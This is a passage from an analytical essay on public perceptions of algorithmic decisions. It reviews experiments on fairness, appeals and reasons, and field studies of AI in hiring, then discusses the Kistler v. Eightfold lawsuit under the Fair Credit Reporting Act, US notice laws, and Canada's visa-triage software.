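A hearing that could not change the result would better distinguish between the two accounts. All of John's hearings could have changed it, so they had instrumental value even when a machine conducted them. If people also valued a hearing conducted by an algorithm that had already decided, as the undergraduates in the 1990 experiment valued a say that came too late, the instrumental account could not explain it. Chen and colleagues also warn that institutions could misuse such hearings.

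### How much the human has to do

Research from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods casts doubt on the idea that the gap comes from concerns about accuracy and would shrink if people saw evidence that an algorithm was accurate. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about three uses of prediction in government: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work. Participants rated the procedure without knowing the outcome of any case.

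On a seven-point fairness scale, participants gave 4.64 to an algorithm whose decision nobody could override, 4.89 to an official working alone, and 5.20 to an official who consulted the algorithm but always analysed the case independently. They thought this combination was the most accurate, which partly explains its higher fairness score. But they did not rate the algorithm alone as significantly less accurate than the official alone, and adjusting for their views on accuracy barely changed the fairness gap between the two.

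The two studies' results may differ because the researchers asked about different things. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked how accurate the predicted risk or chance of success was, while Chen and colleagues asked how often the judge decided correctly. Someone can trust a program to estimate a pupil's chance of graduating and still doubt that it will admit the right pupils. Published accuracy figures might therefore reassure people about the prediction without making the decision more acceptable.

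An official who usually relied on the algorithm, and only sometimes looked into a case, scored 4.84, about the same as an official working alone, even though participants knew how little this official did. Keeping a person formally in charge may therefore win much of the acceptance that real human judgment would, which should worry anyone who relies on human involvement as a safeguard. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an official decided every case the model selected, but this did not protect the parents.

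The preference for humans also depends on who the human is. In the policing case, participants rated a police officer working alone (4.51) no fairer than the algorithm (4.50). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses by American police had reduced trust in officers. An institution that people already distrust may lose little perceived fairness by automating.

### Appeals, audits and impact assessments

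Companies usually don't offer the hearings that courts do, but they can promise other safeguards. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) compared several of these in nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents. Respondents read 20 to 30 short cases in which a computer program chose advertisements, suggested songs, removed videos, selected job applicants or decided insurance claims. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

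In some surveys, the case also included what the company had told the person affected. The simplest statement was a notice that a computer program had made the decision. The table shows the effect of replacing that notice with another statement.

| What the company told the person | Result of the decision not given | Result given |
|---|---|---|
| The person can appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
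| An outside firm audits the system for bias every year | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| A professional oversees the automated decision | −6.5 | No clear difference |
| The company has carried out an impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the appeal consistently made decisions more acceptable to respondents. Martin and Waldman had expected every safeguard to help, and stronger ones to help more. Mentioning an assessment may draw attention to dangers that respondents had not thought of, or sound like something a company does for its own benefit, whereas an appeal gives the person a way to challenge the decision.

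The appeal mattered mainly to people who had lost. It raised the average legitimacy rating of an unfavourable decision from −4 to 18, but that of a favourable one only from 33 to 36. People still rated an unfavourable decision with an appeal as less legitimate than a favourable decision without an appeal.

Respondents also rated automated decisions lower when the decision was important. In the simplest survey, hiring and insurance decisions scored 47 points lower than choices of songs and advertisements. But a bad result lowered ratings more for trivial decisions, by about 60 points for songs and advertisements compared with 27 for hiring and insurance. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get simple things right. Important decisions also started with lower ratings, which left less room for them to fall.

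No safeguard made up for a bad reason. When respondents learned that a decision rested partly on race, the average rating of a favourable result dropped from 33 to −34, and an appeal raised it only to −25. Ratings also fell sharply when the decision was based on the day of the week, although an appeal reversed slightly more of that drop. This fits the earlier warning from Lee and colleagues that an explanation also exposes bad standards.

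### Reasons for a refusal

An appeal is also easier to make if the person knows why the institution refused. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested different kinds of reasons on 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education. Participants read three refusals: an asylum seeker could not move closer to his sister, a mother did not get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate did not get into a master's programme in psychology.

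Some participants read letters signed by an official, and the others read unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, participants rated the automated ones 0.58 points lower for fairness on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average gain from adding a reason across all three refusals.

| Kind of reason | In the daycare letter | Gain with an official's signature | Gain for an automated decision |
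|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The office followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity near the home and the starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What could have changed the result | Considering centres further away could have led to an offer | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause of the result | The chosen centres have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the person's own case helped most, and they helped automated decisions more than human ones. They reduced the gap between the two to about 0.2 points, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker and the graduate. Explaining the cause worked about as well as explaining what could have changed the result, except in the daycare case, where explaining the cause worked better, perhaps because a mother doesn't find it helpful to hear that she could have applied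 to centres further away.

German administrative law allows agencies to omit reasons for some automated decisions, even though an official making the same decision would have to give them. On this evidence, the exemption covers the cases where giving reasons helps most.

The gain in perceived fairness from empty reasons is less welcome. Under Robodebt, the Australian benefits office could probably have made its debt letters seem fairer by adding that it had followed the applicable rules, but this would not have helped anyone find the mistake. An honest account of income averaging would have helped, but it might have made the letters seem less fair by revealing how crude the method was. Henning and Langenbach tested only sensible reasons, so their results do not show how people respond to a clear explanation of a bad rule.

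The experiment also suggests a rough measure of what an agency loses by admitting that it has automated its decisions: the gap between the ratings of the two versions. Participants had only the letter to go on, so a letter written by a program but signed by an official would look just like the human version and would presumably get the same higher rating until somebody found out.

Giving people reasons about their own case cut the loss from disclosure by about two-thirds, from 0.58 to about 0.2. If the loss from exposure stayed the same, the break-even chance of exposure in the earlier model would also fall by two-thirds, and hiding the algorithm would be worthwhile in far fewer cases. This is only an approximation, because the fairness of one letter is not the same as trust in the agency that sent it.

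### When people get what they want

A favourable result seems to increase acceptance more than any explanation does. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, asked 929 people in Germany which options they wanted in four situations: tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. The participants believed an AI system was dividing the options between them and 40 other people. No such system existed, and each participant got their preferred option in a random half of the situations.

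Before they learned the result, participants saw either no explanation, a short list of the factors the system had considered, or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network. The result had by far the largest effect on how fair they found the system, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it. It even changed their opinion of the procedure, which was the same for winners and losers.

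The explanations made no detectable difference, even to people who had just lost. The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a hypothesis with an effect and one without, and these strongly favoured no effect. But Bayes factors depend on how large an effect the researchers allow for in advance, and allowing for a wide range makes small effects harder to detect. The team used its software's default settings, so the explanations might still have had a small benefit.

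This seems to contradict Henning and Langenbach, but the two teams tested different kinds of explanation. Esch and colleagues gave a general description of how the system worked, before anyone knew the result. The reasons that helped most in the letters explained why a particular person had lost. Participants in the allocation experiment also won in some situations and lost in others, and the contrast may have made the result seem more important.

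Favourable results don't do much to make a system legitimate. An institution can't give everyone the result they want when kindergarten places, for example, are limited, so it needs a procedure that the people who lose out can accept. Favourable results may also be wrong. If a benefits office overpaid people, they would probably rate it as fair until it asked for the money back.

### Accepting a decision one opposed

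Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a result they opposed *losers' consent*. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied it by having 181 Americans vote on three workplace proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. Participants were then told that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

The experiment combined two treatments. About half of the participants had earlier talked about their lives and opinions in a 45-minute interview with an AI system. Separately, about half explored an interactive chart of other participants, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted that each person would support the proposal. Users of the chart could read about these people and hear recordings of them describing their experiences.

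Among participants who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this result was less certain. Hearing from people on the other side thus made an unwelcome decision easier to accept but did not noticeably change participants' views on the policies.

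The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not clearly raise their trust in the decision. It also seemed to weaken the effect of the chart, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that those people felt more invested and took defeat harder. One participant judged whether anyone had listened by whether the vote had gone the right way. People can apparently feel heard by a machine without being more likely to accept the result, although the estimates are imprecise because each of the four groups had only 42 to 48 people.

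The increase in trust may not have come from the recordings. The chart also showed how support was distributed, and participants who listened for longer did not trust the decision noticeably more. In later interviews, some said they trusted the result because they could see how others had voted, while people who had not seen the chart suspected that someone had rigged the vote.

The researchers chose which profiles each person saw to make the announced defeats believable, so supporters of the higher minimum wage found themselves among opponents. Trust in the result rose, although the researchers had decided it in advance. This was a reasonable way to study defeat, but a less scrupulous institution could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

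The findings are also hard to apply to a benefit claim or a credit application, because the applicant hasn't lost a vote. They are easier to apply where people compete for something scarce. A mother who didn't get a daycare place might accept the decision more easily after hearing from a parent who did, though nobody has tested this.

### Why these experiments cannot test secrecy

Martin and Waldman conclude that notices do not generally make algorithmic decisions more legitimate. Their surveys do not show that secrecy is harmless, however, because they did not include a company that told people nothing. In every case that mentioned a safeguard, the company told the person about it in a statement that referred to the automated system or decision. Someone who learns that "automated decisions can be appealed" has also received notice that decisions are automated. The surveys therefore compared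 a bare notice with a notice that promised something more.

The closest available comparison is between surveys that included a statement about what the company had told people and separate surveys that did not. When respondents did not know the result of the decision, the average rating was 25.5 without a statement and 18.6 with one. When they knew the result, it was 14.1 without a statement and 19.3 with one. Ratings were therefore lower with a statement in the first case and higher in the second. The averages also combine all five statements and come from different groups of respondents, so they do not show whether notice helps.

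Even a survey designed to study secrecy would face the problem that describing a program to respondents reveals it to them. A typical case began by stating that a computer program decides which advertisements a person sees, so any notice that followed could change only what the person in the story knew. Leaving notice out of the story does not make the program secret either, since respondents may assume that the company told its customers in the usual way.

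If a researcher added that the company had deliberately hidden its software, readers would learn the secret, and the vignette would measure their reaction to exposure, as the experiment on the CDC's health messages did. No vignette can put readers in the position of someone who does not know that an algorithm has judged them, because readers must be told about the algorithm before they can rate its use.

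Someone who doesn't know that an algorithm assessed them has to explain a refusal in some other way. A rejected borrower might blame a prejudiced clerk or bad luck, and someone with a delayed benefit payment might assume the office is slow. Secret assessment could thus reduce trust in an institution even if nobody suspects an algorithm, or it could protect the institution if people blame themselves.

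Researchers could adapt the method of Esch and colleagues to find out. Participants in that study had their own preferences and thought the allocation was real, but they all knew that an AI system was making it. A new experiment could let some participants assume that the organisers had made the allocation, ask them to explain their result and offer them a chance to complain, then reveal that an AI system had made it and measure their trust again. Researchers would have to keep the stakes low and explain the deception afterwards, so the experiment would still be very different from losing a benefit.

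Vignettes nevertheless have strengths. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite earlier tests in which answers to vignettes matched people's actual behaviour well. They also asked their participants whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and the answers were similar to those about the general public. But people who are actually affected may judge a procedure differently from those who only imagine it. In the mock trials of the 1970s, the accused and the onlookers cared about different features of the same procedure.

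These experiments also mostly measured opinions of a particular decision or procedure. Martin and Waldman argue that such opinions shape the legitimacy of the whole company, but their surveys did not test this. Chen and colleagues asked about trust in legal authorities only before participants read the case, so they could not tell whether a machine judge had changed that trust.

Ratings also miss some of the harm that secrecy does. Appeals raised legitimacy more reliably than the other safeguards, but people can appeal a decision only if they know about it. A notice may therefore be essential even if it does little to raise an institution's ratings.

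## Job applicants scored by AI, told and untold

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge hypothetical decisions, but in hiring, researchers have worked with employers to vary how real jobseekers encounter AI, and have recorded what the jobseekers did next. Those jobseekers knew about the AI. For applicants who did not know, the main sources are a lawsuit, a few surveys and some tests by campaigners.

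### Less interest after disclosure

In *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, Keppeler (2024) ran a field experiment on 2,000 people with a public organisation that was approaching possible candidates instead of waiting for them to apply. Candidates were significantly less interested in an offer if the organisation disclosed that it used an AI tool. In a separate exploratory analysis, the tool could predict how well the organisation's managers thought a person fitted a job. It therefore seems to have been of some use to the employer, although people whom managers consider a good fit may not do the job well.

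A second field experiment, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, compared disclosure with silence more directly. Some of its 4,562 jobseekers learned that AI had matched them with a job, some learned that a human had, and a control group learned nothing about the source. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others. The control group behaved much like the people who thought a human had matched them, so employers who don't disclose their use of AI seem to get the response they would get for human work.

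The jobseekers' reactions varied with how they expected AI to affect the quality of the match, the information behind it and the number of competitors. AI could increase competition because a program can recommend a job to thousands of people, far more than a recruiter can. The link between these expectations and participation was strongest among jobseekers with a background in science or technology, who presumably knew more about AI.

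This gives reason to doubt that the disclosure penalty will fade as AI becomes ordinary. The Microsoft engineers who used AI every day did not think less of colleagues who did the same, but a jobseeker who knows AI well may still think they are unlikely to get the job. If jobseekers respond to disclosure mainly because they think their chances are poor, getting used to AI will not change their response.

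Disclosure by one employer may also have a different effect from disclosure by all of them. Someone put off by one advertisement can answer another, but they would have fewer alternatives if every employer that used AI had to say so. The loss of a quarter therefore poorly predicts the effect of a general notice law, though it does show why an employer might not want to be the first to disclose.

Keeping a human involved may not help much at this stage. In an online experiment, *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, participants prepared job applications and then decided whether to submit them under four arrangements: a human evaluator, a language model, and two combinations of both. Fewer applied when a language model was involved, even alongside a human, and the drop was larger among women. The drop came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task.

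### An interview with a machine

The largest field experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), found much less resistance. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

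At the start of the call, the voice agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Everyone who completed an interview then took a standardised test, and a recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
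| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Accepted the offer, among those who received one | 93.64% | 92.14% |
| Would recommend the company to a friend (average, out of 10) | 8.84 | 8.97 |
| Felt that the interviewer discriminated by gender | 5.98% | 3.30% |

An AI interview led to about one extra job offer for every hundred applicants. The differences in offers, starts and retention are statistically reliable, while those in acceptance and recommendation could be due to chance. Applicants gave the two kinds of interview similar ratings for fairness. Yet 61 per cent of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality.

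The AI seems to have done better mainly because it stuck to the guide. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters, who more often ended an interview early. Recruiters also scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own. They knew which interviews the AI had conducted, so they may have been more lenient with applicants they had not met, but the extra hires do not look like mistakes. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were somewhat more likely to still be in the job a month later. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel report that these hires were no less productive.

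Of the applicants who made a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to harm them at work, 65 per cent did. Convenience may explain this better than trust, because the AI could hold the interview as soon as the invitation arrived, whereas a recruiter had to find a time. The AI also called applicants who had not responded to the offer of a choice, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

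About 5 per cent of the AI interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to a machine, and another 7 per cent because the system failed. Only 14 per cent of the applicants invited to the satisfaction survey completed it, and people who had hung up on the AI were perhaps less likely to do so. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the company had no role in the analysis.

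### Why the reactions differ

Keppeler's experiment varied whether the employer disclosed its use of AI. Jabarian and Henkel instead compared an AI interviewer with a human one. Because everyone interviewed by the AI knew what it was, their results show that people can accept an AI interviewer they know about, but not that disclosure has no negative effect.

The AI's role also differed between the studies. Keppeler's candidates heard that an employer had used software in recruiting them. The applicants in the Philippines had 10 to 20 minutes to describe their experience to the AI and ask questions, and they knew that a person would consider what they said. Researchers who study fair procedures would call this process control, even though the applicants exercised it through a machine.

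*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different next steps. About 85 per cent of applicants continued when there was no interview, about 68 per cent when there was a live online interview, and about 40 per cent when there was a one-way interview, in which they recorded answers with nobody on the other end. In a follow-up with invented scenarios, people considered one-way interviews less fair and thought that employers invited more candidates to them. The live group had only 94 applicants, but the gap is large. Talking to no one may have put applicants off, which is different from being put off by a program that replies.

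The candidates also differed. People whom an employer approaches may already have a job and can easily ignore the message. The applicants in the Philippines had applied for work, and most of those surveyed expected AI to have a positive or balanced effect on them. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits structured jobs that attract many applicants, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* Surgeons being recruited by a hospital may react differently.

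None of this shows whether people had good reason to be put off. In the study by Avery and colleagues, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. Yet the commercial AI tool that assessed the recordings scored women higher than human recruiters did, and its scores predicted applicants' success in the job market a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. Some of the women who dropped out might have done better with the tool than with a recruiter.

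### How notice changes the answers

Telling applicants that AI will assess them can also change what an employer measures. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions, because they believed AI values analysis.

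Applicants who know that AI will score them may play up the traits they think it scores highly, which could matter a great deal for some jobs. A clinic that wants a warm receptionist, for example, may get many applicants who try to seem analytical instead. Keeping the AI secret would remove the reason to perform for applicants who don't know about it, but those who merely suspect it may perform as well, and those who guess wrong about what it scores highly will hurt their own chances. If the behaviour comes from a mistaken belief about the system, telling applicants what the system scores is a more direct remedy than hiding its use.

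In the Philippines interviews, applicants also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked recruiters, and made fewer of the small sounds that show someone is listening. In interviews with humans, asking questions and making these sounds were both associated with a lower chance of an offer. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from knowing that the interviewer was a machine and how much from the way it ran the conversation.

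An employer can be open about using an AI interviewer and still secretly score applicants on whether they chose it. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average, so an employer could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a study by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that modelled this. If applicants did not know how their choice was being used, employers would hire more accurately and weaker applicants would lose out. Telling everyone would not fully solve the problem, because weaker applicants would still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

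### What employers can add to a notice

The Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* reports three studies of job advertisements that mentioned AI. Adding information about transparency, such as a statement that an outside firm audits the system, increased trust in the company. Martin and Waldman found no reliable benefit from mentioning audits, but their respondents were judging a decision already made, while the Page Center's participants were reading an advertisement. All the advertisements the Page Center compared mentioned AI, so the studies did not test whether disclosing its use increases trust compared with saying nothing.

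Two studies by Zhou and colleagues, cited in the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), found that applicants reacted better to an organisation if a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Henning and Langenbach's refusal letters showed that giving a reason specific to the case can also help. Both remedies depend on the applicant knowing there was an assessment to review or explain.

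### The case against Eightfold

Many job applicants may not know that algorithms assess them. The hiring-software company Greenhouse surveyed 2,950 jobseekers in April 2026, and 70 per cent said nobody had told them about such assessment, according to AI CERTs. Of the British respondents, 30 per cent had abandoned an application after finding out. These figures are at best a rough guide, because they are second-hand, Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the subject, and respondents may have forgotten a notice they clicked past.

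In January 2026 two Californian jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps employers find and rank applicants. Their suit, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, is unusual among disputes over algorithms because it is chiefly about secrecy. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold compiled reports on people without following the required procedures, not that its software was biased. *Mobley v. Workday*, a still undecided suit against another hiring-software company, is instead about discrimination.

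Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address. She says she received no separate notice that anyone would compile a report on her, no copy of one and no chance to correct it. PayPal did not interview her.

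The complaint describes Eightfold's "Match Score" largely from the company's own publications. The software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's profile with the job description, so it can recognise similar work under different job titles. It then calculates more specific measures, such as how far the applicant's skills overlap with those required, whether the job is a plausible next step, and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done well in it. Finally, it combines these into a prediction based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes are known. It gives a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, which the employer can use to rank applicants.

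Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically look only at applicants ranked near the top. They also allege that Eightfold gathers far more than applicants submit, including social media profiles, location data, internet and device activity, and tracking cookies. Eightfold also, they allege, draws inferences about people's attitudes, intelligence and behaviour.

### A law from 1970

The suit relies mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to control companies that sold files on people to lenders, insurers and employers. The bill's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described one company whose files on 45 million people recorded their drinking, marital troubles and morals, largely from conversations with neighbours. A Senate report explained that a person who does not know that one of these files led to a rejection has no chance to "tell his side of the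 story".

The Act calls such a file a consumer report and the company that sells it a consumer reporting agency. As the complaint sets them out, these are the main duties when an employer uses a report:

| Stage | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before obtaining a report | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get permission |
| Before supplying a report | Agency | Get the employer to certify that it has done this and will follow the other rules |
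| Before rejecting someone because of a report | Employer | Give the applicant a copy and a description of their rights |
| When a person asks | Agency | Disclose the information in the report and its sources |
| When a person disputes something | Agency | Investigate, correct any error and notify the employer |

Agencies must also follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible. The duties give applicants notice and a chance to respond before a rejection, when a correction can still change the result. They provide less explanation. An applicant who received a report with a score of 2.5 could check the listed jobs and skills, but the duties don't clearly require anyone to explain why those led to that score.

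A wilful violation can cost a company between $100 and $1,000 per person, even if the person cannot prove a loss. At one violation each, a successful class action would cost $10 million to $100 million for every 100,000 people. Concealment could therefore become expensive even for a company that no applicant has heard of. A similar Californian law, which the plaintiffs also invoke, sets a minimum of $10,000 for a person who sues individually, but not for class actions such as this one.

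### Alleged and established

Eightfold denies the allegations. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that the company told the press it does not "scrape social media and the like" and that it uses data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency.

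Eightfold has published some of the facts itself, so they are not in much doubt. It produces match scores, and according to its privacy policy, which the complaint cites, it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. This does not necessarily contradict its denial, since a company can obtain such data without scraping it, and a record of someone's programming projects is not what most people mean by social media. The more intrusive claims, about Kistler's location and device activity, rest on "information and belief", the legal phrase for something that plaintiffs think is true but cannot yet prove. Kistler does not know her score, and she has not shown that a low one was the reason PayPal passed her over, since other applicants may have been stronger.

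Kistler has difficulty proving these things partly because of the secrecy she complains of. If the Act applies, she should have received the report before PayPal rejected her, but if it doesn't, she may have to sue to find out what was in it.

Whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies depends largely on where the information comes from. A program that only sorted the CVs an employer had received would look like an ordinary office tool. A company that added information from elsewhere and sold the result would look more like the companies that kept files on people in 1970, when the Act was passed. Eightfold's use of other people's career histories to train its model falls somewhere between the two. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that collecting data to train a scoring algorithm could bring a company under the Act. Built In reports that the government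 withdrew this guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs can still cite its reasoning but can't rely on it as the regulator's current position.

TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers AI developers. The argument has some merit, because Congress could design duties suited to scores rather than files. But the Act's definition of a report is broad and already mentions employment, and Congress was openly worried about computers when it wrote the Act.

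The class action against Eightfold began in a California state court and moved to federal court, where Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it. On 1 October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as a test of whether scoring tools fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). A win for Eightfold on that point would settle what the Act requires, but not whether applicants should know about their scores.

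### The same CV, a different score

In July 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Humanless Resources?*, which reports tests of two recruitment platforms. In the tests, the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. The platforms presented the algorithmic assessment as the default and gave little or no explanation of how they scored CVs.

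These platforms scored CVs inconsistently, though consistency ought to be a program's great advantage over a tired recruiter. Suppose an employer reads only CVs that score at least 70, and a particular CV can score anything from 66 to 74 on a given attempt. That CV has roughly an even chance of being read. An applicant whose CV usually scores 50 would lose nothing from the variation, so most of the harm would fall on people near the cut-off.

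Applicants could hardly discover this themselves, because each sees at most one result and many see none. Privacy International found it by submitting the same CV repeatedly. Even a copy of the report, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, would not reveal the problem, since every fact in it could be correct. Finding this kind of error requires testing the system, which is an argument for outside audits as well as notice to individuals.

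The tests cover two products at a single point in time, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Human recruiters are inconsistent too. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, while those of the AI tool they studied did not. Hiring software evidently varies a good deal in quality, and applicants who do not know which product an employer uses cannot tell how good it is.

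### Notice laws in American states and cities

The United States has no general federal law requiring employers to tell applicants about AI, which is one reason the plaintiffs turned to a 1970 Act. States and cities have passed their own rules. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to notify candidates and publish an annual bias audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions.

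Other states' rules are less settled. Colorado's broader AI law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in April a federal court suspended its enforcement in a case brought by the AI company xAI, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. The state's attorney general had joined the request, partly because legislators might replace the law. Mills describes two measures that cover people who already have jobs. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs. A California bill, awaiting the governor's decision at the end of September, would stop employers from using AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers.

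The best evidence on compliance comes from New York and is discouraging. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Applicants cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

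This lets employers avoid losing applicants without openly breaking a rule. If mentioning AI drives away a quarter of applicants and silence is hard to challenge, the few employers that post notices put themselves at a disadvantage. A law requiring every employer to state whether it used AI would make violations easier to detect, because any employer that said nothing would be breaking it.

### Who gets the blame

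An applicant who objects to a score could blame the employer that used it, the vendor that produced it, or AI in general. Very little research separates the three.

Reactions to the employer are the easiest to find, partly because researchers usually ask about them. Zhou and colleagues' participants thought more highly of an organisation if a manager reviewed the AI's rejection, and participants in the Page Center's study trusted a company more if it described its safeguards. Both results suggest that people hold employers responsible for how they use AI, even if somebody else built it. The British jobseekers who abandoned applications also turned down an employer, whatever they thought of the AI's supplier.

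Kistler and Bhaumik sued only Eightfold, although PayPal had turned Kistler down. Their choice of defendant is weak evidence of whom they blame. One vendor serves many employers, so a suit against it can include far more people than a suit against one employer, and lawyers would sue the vendor for that reason alone. Most applicants would also have trouble blaming a company whose name appears only in a web address.

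There are some signs of wider distrust. In a March 2026 poll by the job site CV-Library, also reported by AI CERTs, 52 per cent of respondents did not trust machines to make hiring decisions, but only 28 per cent avoided jobs that involved them. People who need work may keep applying to employers whose methods they dislike, so the number of applications is a poor guide to trust. Most of the applicants in the Philippines chose the AI, but only as their interviewer, and a human still made the hiring decision.

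Applicants who never learn that AI scored them can blame only the employer or themselves. To find out whom applicants blame when they do learn how they were scored, researchers could run a realistic selection task and reject some participants. Some of those rejected would later learn that the employer's own software had scored them, some that an outside vendor had, and some that a recruiter had. Researchers could then ask each group whether they would apply to the same employer again, and whether they would apply to a different employer that used the same vendor.

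## Canada's visa sorting system: published but still distrusted

Unlike jobseekers, who often have to guess whether an algorithm has ranked them, people who apply to visit Canada can read on a government website that software helps to process their applications, and can download an official assessment of its risks. Yet applicants who compare their cases online struggle to work out why the government refused them or kept them waiting. The software can approve part of an application but cannot refuse one, so error and harsh treatment by the software are less prominent here than in the Australian and Dutch scandals. That makes it easier to see what stays hidden after an institution discloses an algorithm.

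### How the software sorts applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using the software in 2018 for online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated its models for those two countries and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister.

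Applicants have to pass two tests. Eligibility means meeting the requirements of the visa, including showing that they will leave Canada on time. Admissibility concerns matters such as crime, security and health. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, described how the first two models divided this work between software and officers:

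1. Rules written by experienced visa officers pick out applications that need a person's attention, for example because of a criminal record or because a child is travelling alone. These go straight to an officer.
2. Rules that a machine-learning program derived from past applications sort the rest into three tiers of complexity.
3. The software approves the eligibility of everyone in the simplest tier, such as a returning visitor with a good travel record.
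4. Officers decide the eligibility of everyone else.
5. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision.

IRCC says all three current models sort applications and approve the eligibility of straightforward ones. The models use information the department already collects, which can include records from the police and security agencies. Each model is a decision tree, a chain of if-then rules that a person can follow. Government scientists who reviewed the method suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept decision trees because they were easier to explain.

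The department uses the software mainly for speed. It told a parliamentary committee that the software made eligibility assessments of simple applications 87 per cent faster (IRCC, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022).

To test the first models, officers reassessed 10 per cent of the simplest tier every day without knowing that the software had approved those applications. Nalbandian reports that they agreed with the software 99 per cent of the time up to February 2020. This is good evidence that the software rarely approved people whom an officer would have turned down. But the check covered only approvals, so it could not measure how often the software left a straightforward applicant in the slower queue.

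Such mistakes could affect some groups more than others. If officers had been unfairly strict with one group in the past, software that learned from their decisions would mark fewer members of that group as safe to approve. More of them would have to wait for an officer, even though the software never refused anyone. IRCC says it reviews the rules for bias before using them and monitors the results.

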